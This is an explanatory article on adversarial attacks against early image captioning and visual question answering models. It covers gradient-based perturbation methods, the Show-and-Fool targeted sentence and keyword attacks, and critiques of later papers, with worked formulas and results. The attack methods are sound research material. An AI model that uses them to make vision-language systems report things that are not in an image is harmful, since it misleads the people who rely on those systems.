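# Adversarial attacks on image captioning and visual question answering models before foundation models

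## How the captioning and question-answering models worked, and what it means to attack them

An image captioning model writes a sentence that describes a picture, and a visual question answering (VQA) model answers a written question about a picture. From about 2014, researchers built both kinds of model by joining a convolutional neural network (CNN), which turns an image into a set of numbers called features, to a recurrent neural network (RNN), which handles language one word at a time. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose.

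Adversarial examples were already known from image classifiers, which assign a single label to a picture. The first attacks on systems with a language component appeared in late 2017. In September, Xu, Chen and colleagues (*Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, 2017) attacked two VQA models and a model that captions separate regions of an image. In December, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, an attack on models that caption whole images. Both teams described their work as the first of its kind.

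Large multimodal language models now do both tasks by processing image features together with text and writing free-form replies. They have largely replaced the separate captioning and VQA networks described here.

The attacks discussed here all alter the input to a trained model. They don't include poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data.

### From image to sentence

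Show-and-Tell, the simplest captioning model of the period, takes its basic design from machine translation (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014, *Show and Tell*). Translation systems of that time used one network to encode a sentence and a second to decode it into another language. Show-and-Tell replaces the first network with a CNN, so that the system translates an image into a caption.

The encoder is a CNN already trained to classify photographs. Its last hidden layer provides a summary of the image, which the model converts into a vector of 512 numbers, the same size as the vectors that represent words. The decoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of RNN with a memory cell and gates that control what the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. The LSTM receives the image vector once, followed by a special start word. It then produces a raw score, or logit, for every word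 in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a word, which becomes the next input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a stop word.

For an image $x$ and a sentence $S$ made of the words $S_1, \dots, S_N$, the model therefore computes

$$\log P(S \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid x, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}).$$

Training raises this sum for captions written by people. To caption a new image, the system searches for a sentence with a high sum. A quick way is to pick the most likely word at each step. Vinyals and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial sentences at every step and extends each of them. Caption quality fell by about two points when they picked only the most likely word at each step. They also tried giving the LSTM the image vector at every step, but this made results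 worse because the network could then overfit to noise in the image.

Show-Attend-and-Tell, from Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, does supply image information at every step, but not the same information each time. The model takes its features from an earlier layer of the CNN, where they still belong to places in the picture: a grid of 14 by 14 locations, so 196 vectors of 512 numbers each. Before each word, a small network scores every location, using the decoder's current state. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ that sum to one across the locations $i$, and the decoder receives the weighted average

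$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{t,i}\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$. The weights for one word form an attention map. Laid over the picture, the map shows bright patches where the features counted most, for instance on a stop sign at the word "sign".

That is the "soft" version. In the "hard" version, the model picks one location at random, with the attention weights as probabilities. Soft attention keeps the whole model differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change the probability of any word. Kelvin Xu and colleagues wanted that property because it made training simple. Attackers use the same calculation but adjust the image and keep the model's weights fixed.

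### From image and question to answer

VQA models had a similar front end and a much simpler output. Kazemi and Elqursh (2017), in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, described a compact one whose steps are typical:

1. A 152-layer CNN turns the image into a 14-by-14 grid with 2,048 features at each location.
2. An LSTM processes the question word by word, and its final state, 1,024 numbers, represents the question.
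3. A small network combines the question vector with the features at each location and produces two attention maps, each of which yields one weighted average of the image features.
4. A classifier takes both averages and the question vector, and assigns a probability to each of 3,000 answers.

The 3,000 answers are the most frequent ones in the training data, and the model cannot give any others. They cover 92% of the answers in the validation set. Attention improved the model's accuracy modestly, from 57.7% to 61.0% on the first version of the VQA dataset.

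To an attacker, a VQA model of this period is an image classifier with a second input, the question. The attacker has one output to change, and its possible values form a known list. Some of those values are near-duplicates. Asked for the colour of a ball, Kazemi and Elqursh's model gave "red and white" a probability of 0.33 and "white and red" 0.19, as separate answers. The question complicates the attack because it affects both the attention maps and the final choice, so an image that produces a wrong answer to one question may not do so for the next.

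### The datasets

Most of the experiments use images from MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes containing several objects. The release that Vinyals and colleagues used has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, each with five human-written captions. Attackers usually take their source images from the validation set, which the model was not trained on.

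The VQA dataset adds questions to the same photographs. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked paid workers for questions that any person could answer from the picture but that would stump a "smart robot". They collected three questions for each of 204,721 images and ten answers to each question. A model's answer earns a third of a mark for each of the ten people who gave it, up to a maximum of one mark. VQA 2.0 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers. This makes it harder to score well by relying on a language prior, the tendency to favour answers that suit the question whatever the image shows.

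Visual Genome is used for work on image regions. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) reports that the dataset contains 108,077 images with an average of 35 objects in each, along with the objects' attributes and the relationships between them.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The perturbation, written $\delta$, is what the attacker adds to the image. Finding a good one is an optimisation problem with two demands that pull against each other: the model must give the wanted output, and the change must stay small. One common form puts both into a single sum,

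$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathrm{loss}(x+\delta),$$

with the condition that $x+\delta$ is still a valid image. The loss is a number that falls as the model's output approaches the target. A larger constant $c$ makes success likelier and the change more visible. The other form minimises the loss alone and forbids any perturbation larger than a bound $B$. The two forms lead to different habits. An attack with a penalty keeps shrinking the perturbation after it has succeeded, while an attack with a bound has no reason to, so the sizes that papers of the two kinds report are not a fair comparison of how fragile the models are.

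The size of a change can be measured in several ways. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Dividing the $L_2$ norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture. Inception-v3, the CNN inside the copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues attacked, takes an input of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values in all. On the scale from −1 to 1 that they used, an $L_2$ norm of 2 is a root-mean-square change of about half a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues set their bound at 20 such steps, about forty times as much, although their examples averaged less than 10.

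Three methods for classifiers recur throughout the captioning and VQA work.

**The fast gradient sign method.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(x, y)\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss on that label. The method ignores how steep the gradient is and moves every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that an attacker can aim for a chosen label $t$ instead by subtracting the sign of the gradient for $t$. The method assumes that networks behave in a largely linear way. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input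 by $\epsilon$ in the right direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. In the best-known demonstration, changing pixel values by about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store changed a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon".

**Iterative versions.** Kurakin and colleagues, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), replaced the single step with many smaller ones of size $\alpha$. After each step the method clips the result, so that no value strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original:

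$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(x_i, t))\big).$$

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes longer than single-step FGSM and succeeds more often. It is also called the basic iterative method (BIM) and, as the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes, projected gradient descent (PGD). A later variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the steps before it.

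**The Carlini-Wagner attack.** Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went after the smallest perturbation that works. They solved the penalty form of the problem with a loss built on logits,

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for label $i$. The loss is positive while some other label leads the target, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$. A larger margin yields an example that the model misclassifies with more confidence. The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds, and it writes each pixel value as a tanh function of a free variable, so that no step can leave the valid range.

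Carlini and Wagner chose logits empirically, after comparing seven losses and finding a threefold difference in the size of the perturbations they produced. Losses based on probabilities did badly, in part because their gradient is tiny near the original image and then grows exponentially, so no single value of $c$ works for the whole search. The new attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

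### What the attacker knows

All three methods use the gradient, which the attacker needs the model to compute. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the architecture and all the trained weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and can at most submit images and collect outputs. The attacker can instead build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Carlini and Wagner defended their white-box assumption on the grounds that an attacker can train a substitute for a hidden model and attack that.

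A gray-box attacker knows part of the model, which in this literature usually means the encoder. Kelvin Xu and colleagues used a published CNN without retraining it, Kazemi and Elqursh kept their CNN's weights fixed, and Vinyals and colleagues did the same because changing the weights made the captions worse. The gray-box setting is therefore fairly realistic, since anyone who correctly guessed which public CNN such a system used would already have its image encoder.

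An attack can also be untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the output changes at all, or targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the model produces the output the attacker chose. Both goals are meaningful for a classifier, but success in an untargeted attack on a captioning model means little if any change counts, because replacing "road" with "street" would be enough.

### Why a caption is a harder target than a label

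Chen and colleagues gave several reasons why moving from labels to sentences changes more than the scale of the problem. The ImageNet classifiers that Carlini and Wagner attacked have 1,000 labels, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the size used in Show-Attend-and-Tell, allows $10^{40}$ ten-word strings. Treating each caption as its own class would produce more classes than there are training images, and many of those classes would mean the same thing.

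An attack on a classifier only has to raise one logit above the others, but an attack on a caption has to do this for the right word at every position. The logits at each position also depend on the words already chosen, so one wrong word early on changes the input to every later step. The rest of the sentence can then drift away from the target, even if the altered image raises the logits of the target words.

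The number of possible sentences overstates the difficulty, because captioning models produce a narrow range of them in practice. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their model's top captions appeared word for word in the training data. It may be impossible for any perturbation to produce a sentence unlike anything in that data. Chen and colleagues accordingly took their targets from captions that the model had produced for other images. Their success rates therefore measure how often an attack can move a model from one of its usual sentences to another, which is a weaker result than making it write any chosen sentence.

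Because different sentences can mean the same thing, it is also hard to decide whether an attack worked. The strictest test is exact match, in which every word must agree. BLEU, a more lenient score from machine translation, measures the share of word sequences in one caption that also occur in a reference caption. BLEU-1 uses single words, while BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words. BLEU also penalizes captions that are too short, but the calculations below leave out this penalty.

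For example, two of Show-and-Tell's top three captions for one photograph were "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and "A stop sign on the corner of a street". Exact match counts them as different. Seven of the nine words in the second occur in the first, for a BLEU-1 of 0.78, but the two share no three-word sequence, so BLEU-4 is zero. Changing "A man holding a tennis racquet on a court" to "A woman holding a tennis racquet on a court" gets the person wrong, but BLEU-4 is still 0.75.

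METEOR, another translation score, aligns the words of two sentences, counting shared stems and synonyms as matches. It then combines the share of words matched in each sentence and subtracts a penalty when the matched words are in a different order. It handles paraphrase better than BLEU does, but its scores are hard to interpret without reference points. On MSCOCO, Vinyals and colleagues reported METEOR scores of 0.09 for random captions, 0.24 for their model and 0.25 for human captions measured against other people's captions of the same image. (On BLEU-4 the model scored higher than the humans, 27.7 to 21.7 on a scale of 100, though human raters clearly preferred the human captions.) Xiaojun Xu and colleagues used three METEOR thresholds, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25, above which a caption counted as matching the attacker's target. They were comparing short descriptions of regions with a single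 target phrase, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those on MSCOCO. Still, the lowest threshold is lenient, since MSCOCO captions copied from the most similar training image scored 0.157.

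## Making a captioning model produce a chosen sentence

Show-and-Fool's targeted caption method searches for a small change to a photograph that makes Show-and-Tell output exactly a chosen sentence. In one example, Chen and colleagues altered a picture of a stop sign until the model captioned it "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". A looser variant requires only certain keywords, in any order. The attack is white-box and follows Carlini and Wagner in minimising the squared size of the perturbation plus $c$ times a loss. The new part is the loss, which has to score a whole sentence.

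### Keeping the pixels valid

Pixel values in this version of Show-and-Tell run from −1 to 1. The attack uses Adam, an optimiser that sets each step from the recent history of the gradients, and Adam would happily push some values out of that range. An attacker could clip them back after every step, but Carlini and Wagner warned that clipping can work poorly with optimisers of this kind, because it changes the image without correcting the stored history. Chen and colleagues therefore used Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, which keeps every value in range. They set $y = \operatorname{arctanh}(x)$ for the original image $x$ and searched for the $w$ that solves

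$$\min_{w}\; \|\tanh(y+w)-\tanh(y)\|_2^2 + c\cdot \mathrm{loss}\big(\tanh(y+w)\big).$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the original image. The substitution also makes pixel values change more slowly near the ends of the range. A step of 0.005 in $w$, the learning rate in these experiments, changes a mid-grey value by 0.64 of a brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale, but a nearly white value of 0.95 by only 0.06 of a level. The arctanh is infinite at −1 and 1, so an implementation has to adjust the range very slightly.

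The tanh trick is convenient but probably not essential. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on handwritten digits, clipping after each step gave perturbations of almost the same average size (3.41, against 3.47 with tanh) when the loss function was good.

### Scoring a whole sentence

Chen and colleagues tried two losses. The more direct one is the negative log-probability of the target sentence,

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{log-prob}}(x+\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(S_t \mid x+\delta, S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}),$$

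where $S_N$ is the stop word. Vinyals and colleagues trained Show-and-Tell by minimising the same sum over the model's weights. The attack minimises it over the image.

To compute the sum, the attacker feeds the decoder the words of the target, so the decoder scores "bear" as if it had already produced "A brown teddy". Normally, a captioning model takes each word it picks as its next input. If the attack did the same, the decoder might begin with something like "A red stop sign", and the gradient would show how to make "bear" follow "stop sign", which doesn't help produce the target. Feeding in the target also lets the attack work on all the positions at once and avoids differentiating through the choice of a word, which is discrete.

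The other loss applies Carlini and Wagner's logit margin at each position:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{margin}}(x+\delta) = \sum_{t}\max\Big(-\epsilon,\; \max_{k\neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big).$$

Here $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$. The constant $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the target word's logit should exceed the highest logit of any other word. It corresponds to $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack and is unrelated to the pixel bound $\epsilon$ of the fast gradient sign method. Chen and colleagues set this margin to 1 in their main experiments.

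Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with logits of 2.0 for "dog", 1.5 for "cat" and 4.0 for "cake", and the target word at this position is "dog". The closest rival is "cake", so the term is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. The gradient raises "dog" and lowers "cake" at equal rates and does not act on "cat". Once "dog" reaches 3.2 and "cake" falls to 2.8, the model picks "dog" and the term is −0.4, but the attack continues because the lead is still less than 1. At 3.6 against 2.4, the lead is 1.2, so the term is held at −1 and its gradient is zero. The optimiser can then work on positions where the target word is still behind, or on shrinking the perturbation.

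The log-probability loss has no such stopping point. In the same example, the probability of "dog" starts at 0.11, for a loss of 2.20. At the logits where the margin loss stops decreasing, the probability is 0.70 and the log-probability loss is 0.35, and gradient descent would continue to reduce it.

Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing defended models because the slope of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. This argument applies to a loss built on $p$ itself. The slope of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is close to 1 when the target word is improbable, so the log-probability loss still gives the attack a strong gradient in that case. However, it can fail numerically. On networks trained with defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner found probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded both them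 and the gradient to zero.

### What a positive lead guarantees

If the target word scores highest at every position when the attack feeds the decoder the target sentence, a decoder that always picks the most likely word must produce that sentence from its own choices. At the first position, its only inputs are the image and the start word, as during the attack, so it picks $S_1$. Its next input is then $S_1$, again as during the attack, so it picks $S_2$, and so on up to the stop word.

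The stop word must also score higher than the other words at its position. As printed, the sum in the margin loss ends one position before the stop word, so the model could still continue past the last word of the target even with a perfect score. Other attacks do fail in this way. In *Supplementary Material for Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues aimed for "A baby is laying on a bed with a laptop" and got the sentence with "and a cord" added. In another attempt, the model stopped early and left out "in the background".

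With beam search, the guarantee fails even if the stop word leads at its position. Beam search ranks sentences by their total probability, and a sentence whose every word leads at its position can still have a lower total than another sentence. Chen and colleagues print the three best captions for each example, which requires a decoder that keeps several candidates, and their released code includes a setting for beam size.

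Suppose the target caption is "a dog". At the first position, "a" has a probability of 0.6 and "two" has 0.2. After "a", "dog" has a probability of 0.3 and no other word has more than 0.1. Each target word is three times as likely as the next most likely word, a lead of 1.1 in logits, which is enough to reduce the margin loss to zero. But if "dogs" follows "two" with a probability of 0.95, "two dogs" has a total probability of 0.19 and "a dog" only 0.18, so a beam search that keeps two candidates will output "two dogs".

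The log-probability loss does offer a condition that covers both decoders. If the loss falls below $\log 2$, about 0.69, the target sentence and every partial sentence leading to it have probabilities above one half, so no competitor of the same length can be more probable at any step. This condition is demanding, since the probabilities for ten words and a stop word have to average about 0.94 per position. The experiment is sound without a guarantee from either loss because Chen and colleagues ran the decoder on each altered image and compared the caption with the target. If beam search had preferred another sentence, the attack would have counted as a failure.

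### The objection about the normaliser

To get from log-probabilities to logits, Chen and colleagues wrote a caption's log-probability as the sum of its words' logits minus a "constant", the softmax normaliser $\log\sum_k \exp z_t^{(k)}$ summed over the word positions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) objected in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning* that the normaliser depends on the perturbation and so can't be dropped.

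They are right, because in the three-word example the normaliser falls from 4.20 to 3.95 as the attack changes the logits. A loss that only added up the target's logits could also reward a useless change. For example, adding 5 to all three logits raises "dog" from 2.0 to 7.0 but leaves every probability unchanged, so "cake" remains the most probable word.

The margin loss doesn't depend on the faulty step. It subtracts one logit from another at the same position, where both words share the same normaliser, so the normaliser cancels:

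$$z^{(\text{cake})}-z^{(\text{dog})} = \log p^{(\text{cake})}-\log p^{(\text{dog})} = \log\frac{0.821}{0.111} = 2.0.$$

Adding 5 to every logit leaves this at 2.0. The log-probability loss keeps the normaliser in full. Chen and colleagues' published success rates come from these two losses, so the error spoils a line of their derivation and none of their results. (In a 2019 rerun, the plain sum of logits did do worse than the margin loss.)

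Yan Xu and colleagues separately objected that the margin loss judges each word as if the decoder had already produced the target's previous words, when it should compare the target with whole rival sentences. This makes no difference for a decoder that takes the most likely word at each step, once every target word leads its rivals. But beam search can still choose a rival sentence with a higher total probability, as in the "two dogs" example.

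Their own alternative compares whole sentences, but it can still miss the strongest rival because it searches for it one word at a time. The search adds a bonus of 1 to the log-probability of every wrong word. At the first position, "a" scores −0.51 and "two" scores −0.61 with its bonus, so the search follows "a" and never reaches "two dogs".

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from the MSCOCO validation set. The target for each was the caption Show-and-Tell gave to another randomly chosen validation image. They counted an attack as a success only if the model's top caption matched the target word for word.

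The constant $c$ started at 1, and the attack multiplied it by 10 until it found an adversarial example. It then tried values between those that had failed and those that had worked, to find the smallest $c$ that worked. The search had five rounds, each testing one value of $c$ with 1,000 steps of Adam. A round took about 38 seconds on one consumer graphics card, so all five would take just over three minutes per image. This is fairly short compared with the 20 rounds of 10,000 steps that Carlini and Wagner allowed when they compared losses for classifiers. A longer search might have found smaller perturbations, so the perturbation sizes below are best read as upper limits on what the attack needs.

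With the margin loss, 95.8% of the attacks succeeded, and the successful perturbations had an average $L_2$ norm of 2.213. With the log-probability loss, 95.4% succeeded, and the average norm was 1.858, which is 16% smaller. Carlini and Wagner's work on classifiers had suggested that the logit-based margin loss would do better. It may have produced larger perturbations because it requires the right word's logit to lead by 1, which can mean changing the image further after that word already ranks first.

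In two examples, the runner-up captions also resembled the target. After the attack on the stop sign, the model's second choice was the same teddy bear "sitting" on the bed, and its third was a "large" brown one. For a picture of a tennis player, attacked to give "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom", the third caption put her in front of a bathroom mirror, which the target didn't mention. In these examples, the perturbation seems to have given the decoder the features of a different scene, which it described in several of its usual ways.

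Most of the failures came close. For the images on which no value of $c$ worked, Chen and colleagues compared the model's top five captions with the target:

| $c$ | Margin loss: $L_2$ | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Log-probability loss: $L_2$ | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.252 | 0.258 | 1.50 | 0.354 | 0.362 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.415 | 0.407 | 2.64 | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| 100 | 7.69 | 0.361 | 0.375 | 5.09 | 0.485 | 0.469 |
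| 1,000 | 16.03 | 0.402 | 0.403 | 11.15 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| 10,000 | 23.31 | 0.417 | 0.399 | 19.69 | 0.531 | 0.498 |

A METEOR score of 0.4 is well above the 0.25 for human captions of the same image compared with each other, although the comparison is generous because it uses five captions per image. The failed captions evidently shared much of their wording with the target.

Raising $c$ from 10 to 10,000 increased the average perturbation under the margin loss almost sevenfold but barely changed the scores. If perturbation size had been the limit on these 42 images, the scores should have kept rising. More likely, the optimiser got stuck or the decoder assigned a higher probability to a close paraphrase.

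### How small the change is

An $L_2$ norm of 2.213 is a root-mean-square change of $2.213/\sqrt{268{,}203} = 0.0043$ per value, or 0.54 of a brightness step, which is too small to see.

The average change to a pixel value is also smaller than the gap between adjacent values in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Some pixels change by more than the average and others by less, and a change of less than half that gap can disappear when the attacker saves the picture. Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding cannot be ignored when changes are this small. They rounded every image before counting a success and, where rounding had weakened the attack, changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, which it always did. Show-and-Fool's published procedure has no such step. Its 95.8% success rate therefore applies to unrounded images, and the rate for saved files could be somewhat lower, although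 the required lead of 1 gives the attack some protection against rounding.

Forcing a captioning model to produce a chosen sentence takes a perturbation about as large as forcing a classifier to produce a chosen label, although Chen and colleagues call attacking a captioning model "strictly harder". Carlini and Wagner needed an average $L_2$ norm of 0.96 to force a randomly chosen label on Inception-v3, the same type of CNN that Show-and-Tell uses in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so this equals 1.92 on Chen and colleagues' scale. A complete sentence needed 2.213 with the margin loss, about 15% more than the label, and slightly less than the label with the log-probability loss. The photographs, the CNN's weights and the search settings all differed, so these small gaps mean little, but a sentence clearly doesn't require a perturbation ten times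 as large as a label does.

The design of Show-and-Tell suggests why. The decoder receives the image once, as a vector of 512 numbers, and everything it writes follows from that vector. An attacker therefore only has to alter the picture so that this one vector leads the decoder to write the target sentence, without making a separate change for each word.

### What the choice of targets does to the success rate

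Each target in this experiment is the model's own caption for another photograph, so at least one vector, that photograph's, is certain to produce it.

Chen and colleagues chose the targets this way to keep the captioning model's own limitations out of the success rate. They argued that a model that has never seen a sentence in the passive voice can't be expected to write one. This limitation is large. When Vinyals and colleagues later cut the beam size from 20 to 3, which gave better captions, the share copied from the training data only fell from 80% to 60%. Stock sentences also make the attack easier, because once the decoder has written "A man riding a wave on top of a", it is already likely to write "surfboard" next.

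Yan Xu and colleagues used their own attack to try other kinds of target sentences on three captioning models. They could force a passive sentence only on Show-Attend-and-Tell, while captions from Show-and-Tell and a third model stayed in the active voice. None of the models produced a target with an attributive clause (a clause that describes a noun, such as "that is sitting on a table"). Xu and colleagues call this a simple test and show one example of each kind, so it gives no success rate, and a stronger attack might have worked better.

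Show-and-Fool also reports an untargeted attack, which only pushed the model away from its original caption. Both of the resulting captions it shows, from Show-Attend-and-Tell, are ungrammatical. An attack can therefore push a model of this type away from its usual sentences, but the output may be gibberish. The captions from the paper's targeted attacks are fluent in good part because the target sentences were fluent.

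### A variant with complex numbers

In *Fooled by Imagination*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the loss on words with a loss on the decoder's internal output. For each image, their version of Show-and-Tell produces 20 vectors of 512 numbers, one for each possible position in the caption, which the last layer turns into words. The attacker runs the model on a picture that already has the wanted caption, records these vectors, and tries to alter the other image so that it produces the same ones. This method is therefore also limited to reachable targets.

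The unusual step is to multiply the target's vectors by the imaginary unit $i$. Write $a$ for an entry in the attacked image's vectors and $b$ for the matching entry in the target's. The loss is the modulus of the squared difference,

$$\big|(ib-a)^2\big| = \sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4a^2b^2} = a^2+b^2,$$

plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra dimension makes the perturbation both more effective and harder to see.

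The algebra doesn't support this. The attacker can change $a$ but not $b$, so $b^2$ is constant and doesn't affect the gradient. Minimising $a^2+b^2$ therefore pulls $a$ towards zero, whatever the target is. The ordinary squared difference, $(a-b)^2 = a^2-2ab+b^2$, pulls $a$ towards $b$ because it includes the term $-2ab$, which the complex version lacks. The paper's pseudocode also uses $a^2+b^2$. If the attack did steer the model towards chosen captions, its code must have computed something else.

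Zhang and colleagues report a BLEU-4 score of 0.801 between their generated captions and the target captions, against 0.417 for Show-and-Fool. They do not report how often a whole sentence matched its target exactly. Their four BLEU scores for Show-and-Fool (0.723, 0.616, 0.514 and 0.417) are identical to those Chen and colleagues published for their failed attacks at $c = 10{,}000$. The comparison therefore appears to leave out the 95.8% of attacks in which the caption matched the target exactly and BLEU-4 would be 1. If those attacks were included, Show-and-Fool's average would be about 0.98.

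## Forcing or removing particular words

An attacker can make a captioning model report a dog that isn't in the picture by forcing only the word "dog" into the caption and letting the model write the rest. In several experiments, attacks on particular words did worse than attacks on complete sentences, even though many more captions count as a success when only certain words are required.

### Keywords in any position

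Show-and-Fool's keyword method takes a set of words $K_1,\dots,K_M$, which the model may use in any order. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{keyword}}(x+\delta)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\,\min_{t}\,\max\Big(-\epsilon,\;\max_{k\neq K_j}z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(K_j)}\Big).$$

The inner term is the logit margin from the full-caption attack. The minimum over positions $t$ means that each keyword's loss depends only on the position where its logit is closest to the highest one. If the logit for "dog" is 3.0 below the highest at the second position and 0.8 below at the fifth, its loss is 0.8, and the gradient comes only from the fifth position.

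The logits at each position depend on the words before it, and in a keyword attack the attacker has no target sentence to feed the decoder. Chen and colleagues started with the caption of the unaltered image and replaced it after every five optimiser steps with the model's caption for the current image. Suppose the first caption is "A cake that is sitting on a table" and the attack makes "dog" the highest-scoring word at the second position. The next caption then begins "A dog", and all the later logits change, including those of any other keyword whose logit had been rising at a later position.

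Two keywords can also compete for one position. If "dog" leads "cat" by 0.1 at the second position and both lead every other word, their losses there are −0.1 and 0.1. The total suggests the attack has nearly succeeded, but only one of the words can occupy that position. Chen and colleagues added a gate to prevent this. Wherever one keyword already ranks first, the gate replaces the loss of every other keyword at that position with a number far larger than any logit. The minimum loss for "cat" then falls at another position.

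For each image, Chen and colleagues took keywords from the model's caption for another randomly chosen photograph, using only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. An attack succeeded if the new caption contained all the keywords. With the margin loss, 97.1% of attacks succeeded for one keyword, 97.5% for two and 96.0% for three.

| Target | Margin loss: success | $L_2$ | Log-probability loss: success | $L_2$ |
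|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Complete caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

Forcing two or three keywords took a larger average perturbation than forcing a complete caption. The keywords can't be a harder goal, because they come from a caption that the model wrote, and any perturbation that produces the whole caption also produces the keywords. The search is the more likely cause, since the keyword attack's loss changes each time the model writes a new caption, while the full-caption attack has one fixed target sentence.

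In the best-known example, the keywords were "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", and a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 1.284 changed the caption of a cake to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The second-ranked caption left out the cat, and the third left out the frisbee. For a photograph of a bus, the keywords "tub", "bathroom" and "sink" gave "A bathroom with a sink, toilet and tub". The model evidently added the toilet, which was not a keyword, to fill in a familiar scene, as it did when it added broccoli to a plate of meat.

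The three-keyword attacks that failed usually still produced captions with some of the keywords. At the largest value of $c$, every caption from a failed attack contained at least one of the three, and the average was 1.59.

### Words in fixed positions

The keyword method gives the attacker no control over where a word appears. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds this control by using partial captions, which fix the words at some positions and leave the others free. For a photograph of a double-decker bus, one target was "A bird is … over a … of water", where each gap stands for one free word. The attack made Show-Attend-and-Tell produce the caption "A bird is sitting over a truck of water".

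Write $S_F$ for the fixed words and $S_H$ for the free ones. The probability that the model's caption agrees with the target is a sum over every way to fill the gaps:

$$P(S_F\mid x+\delta)=\sum_{S_H}P(S_F,S_H\mid x+\delta).$$

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three gaps give $10^{12}$ terms, so an attacker can't compute the sum directly.

A small case shows what the sum measures. The target is "a … dog", and only two words can fill the gap: "brown", with a probability of 0.6, and "small", with 0.4. The word "dog" follows "brown" with a probability of 0.1 and "small" with 0.5. The partial caption then has a probability of

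$$0.6\times 0.1+0.4\times 0.5=0.06+0.20=0.26.$$

A higher sum doesn't guarantee a successful attack. A decoder that always picks the most likely next word starts with "a brown", and "a brown dog" contributes only 0.06 of the 0.26. The other 0.20 comes from "a small dog", which this decoder never writes. An attack could raise the probability of "dog" after "small" to 1, which would increase the sum to 0.46, but the decoder would still write "a brown", after which "dog" has a probability of only 0.1.

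### Weighing many ways to fill the gaps

Yan Xu and colleagues' first method is a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to handle unobserved quantities. It introduces a guess $q$ at the probabilities of the free words, with a separate distribution for each gap, and splits the log of the sum into two parts:

$$\ln P(S_F\mid x+\delta)=\sum_{S_H}q(S_H)\ln\frac{P(S_F,S_H\mid x+\delta)}{q(S_H)}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(S_H\mid S_F,x+\delta)\big).$$

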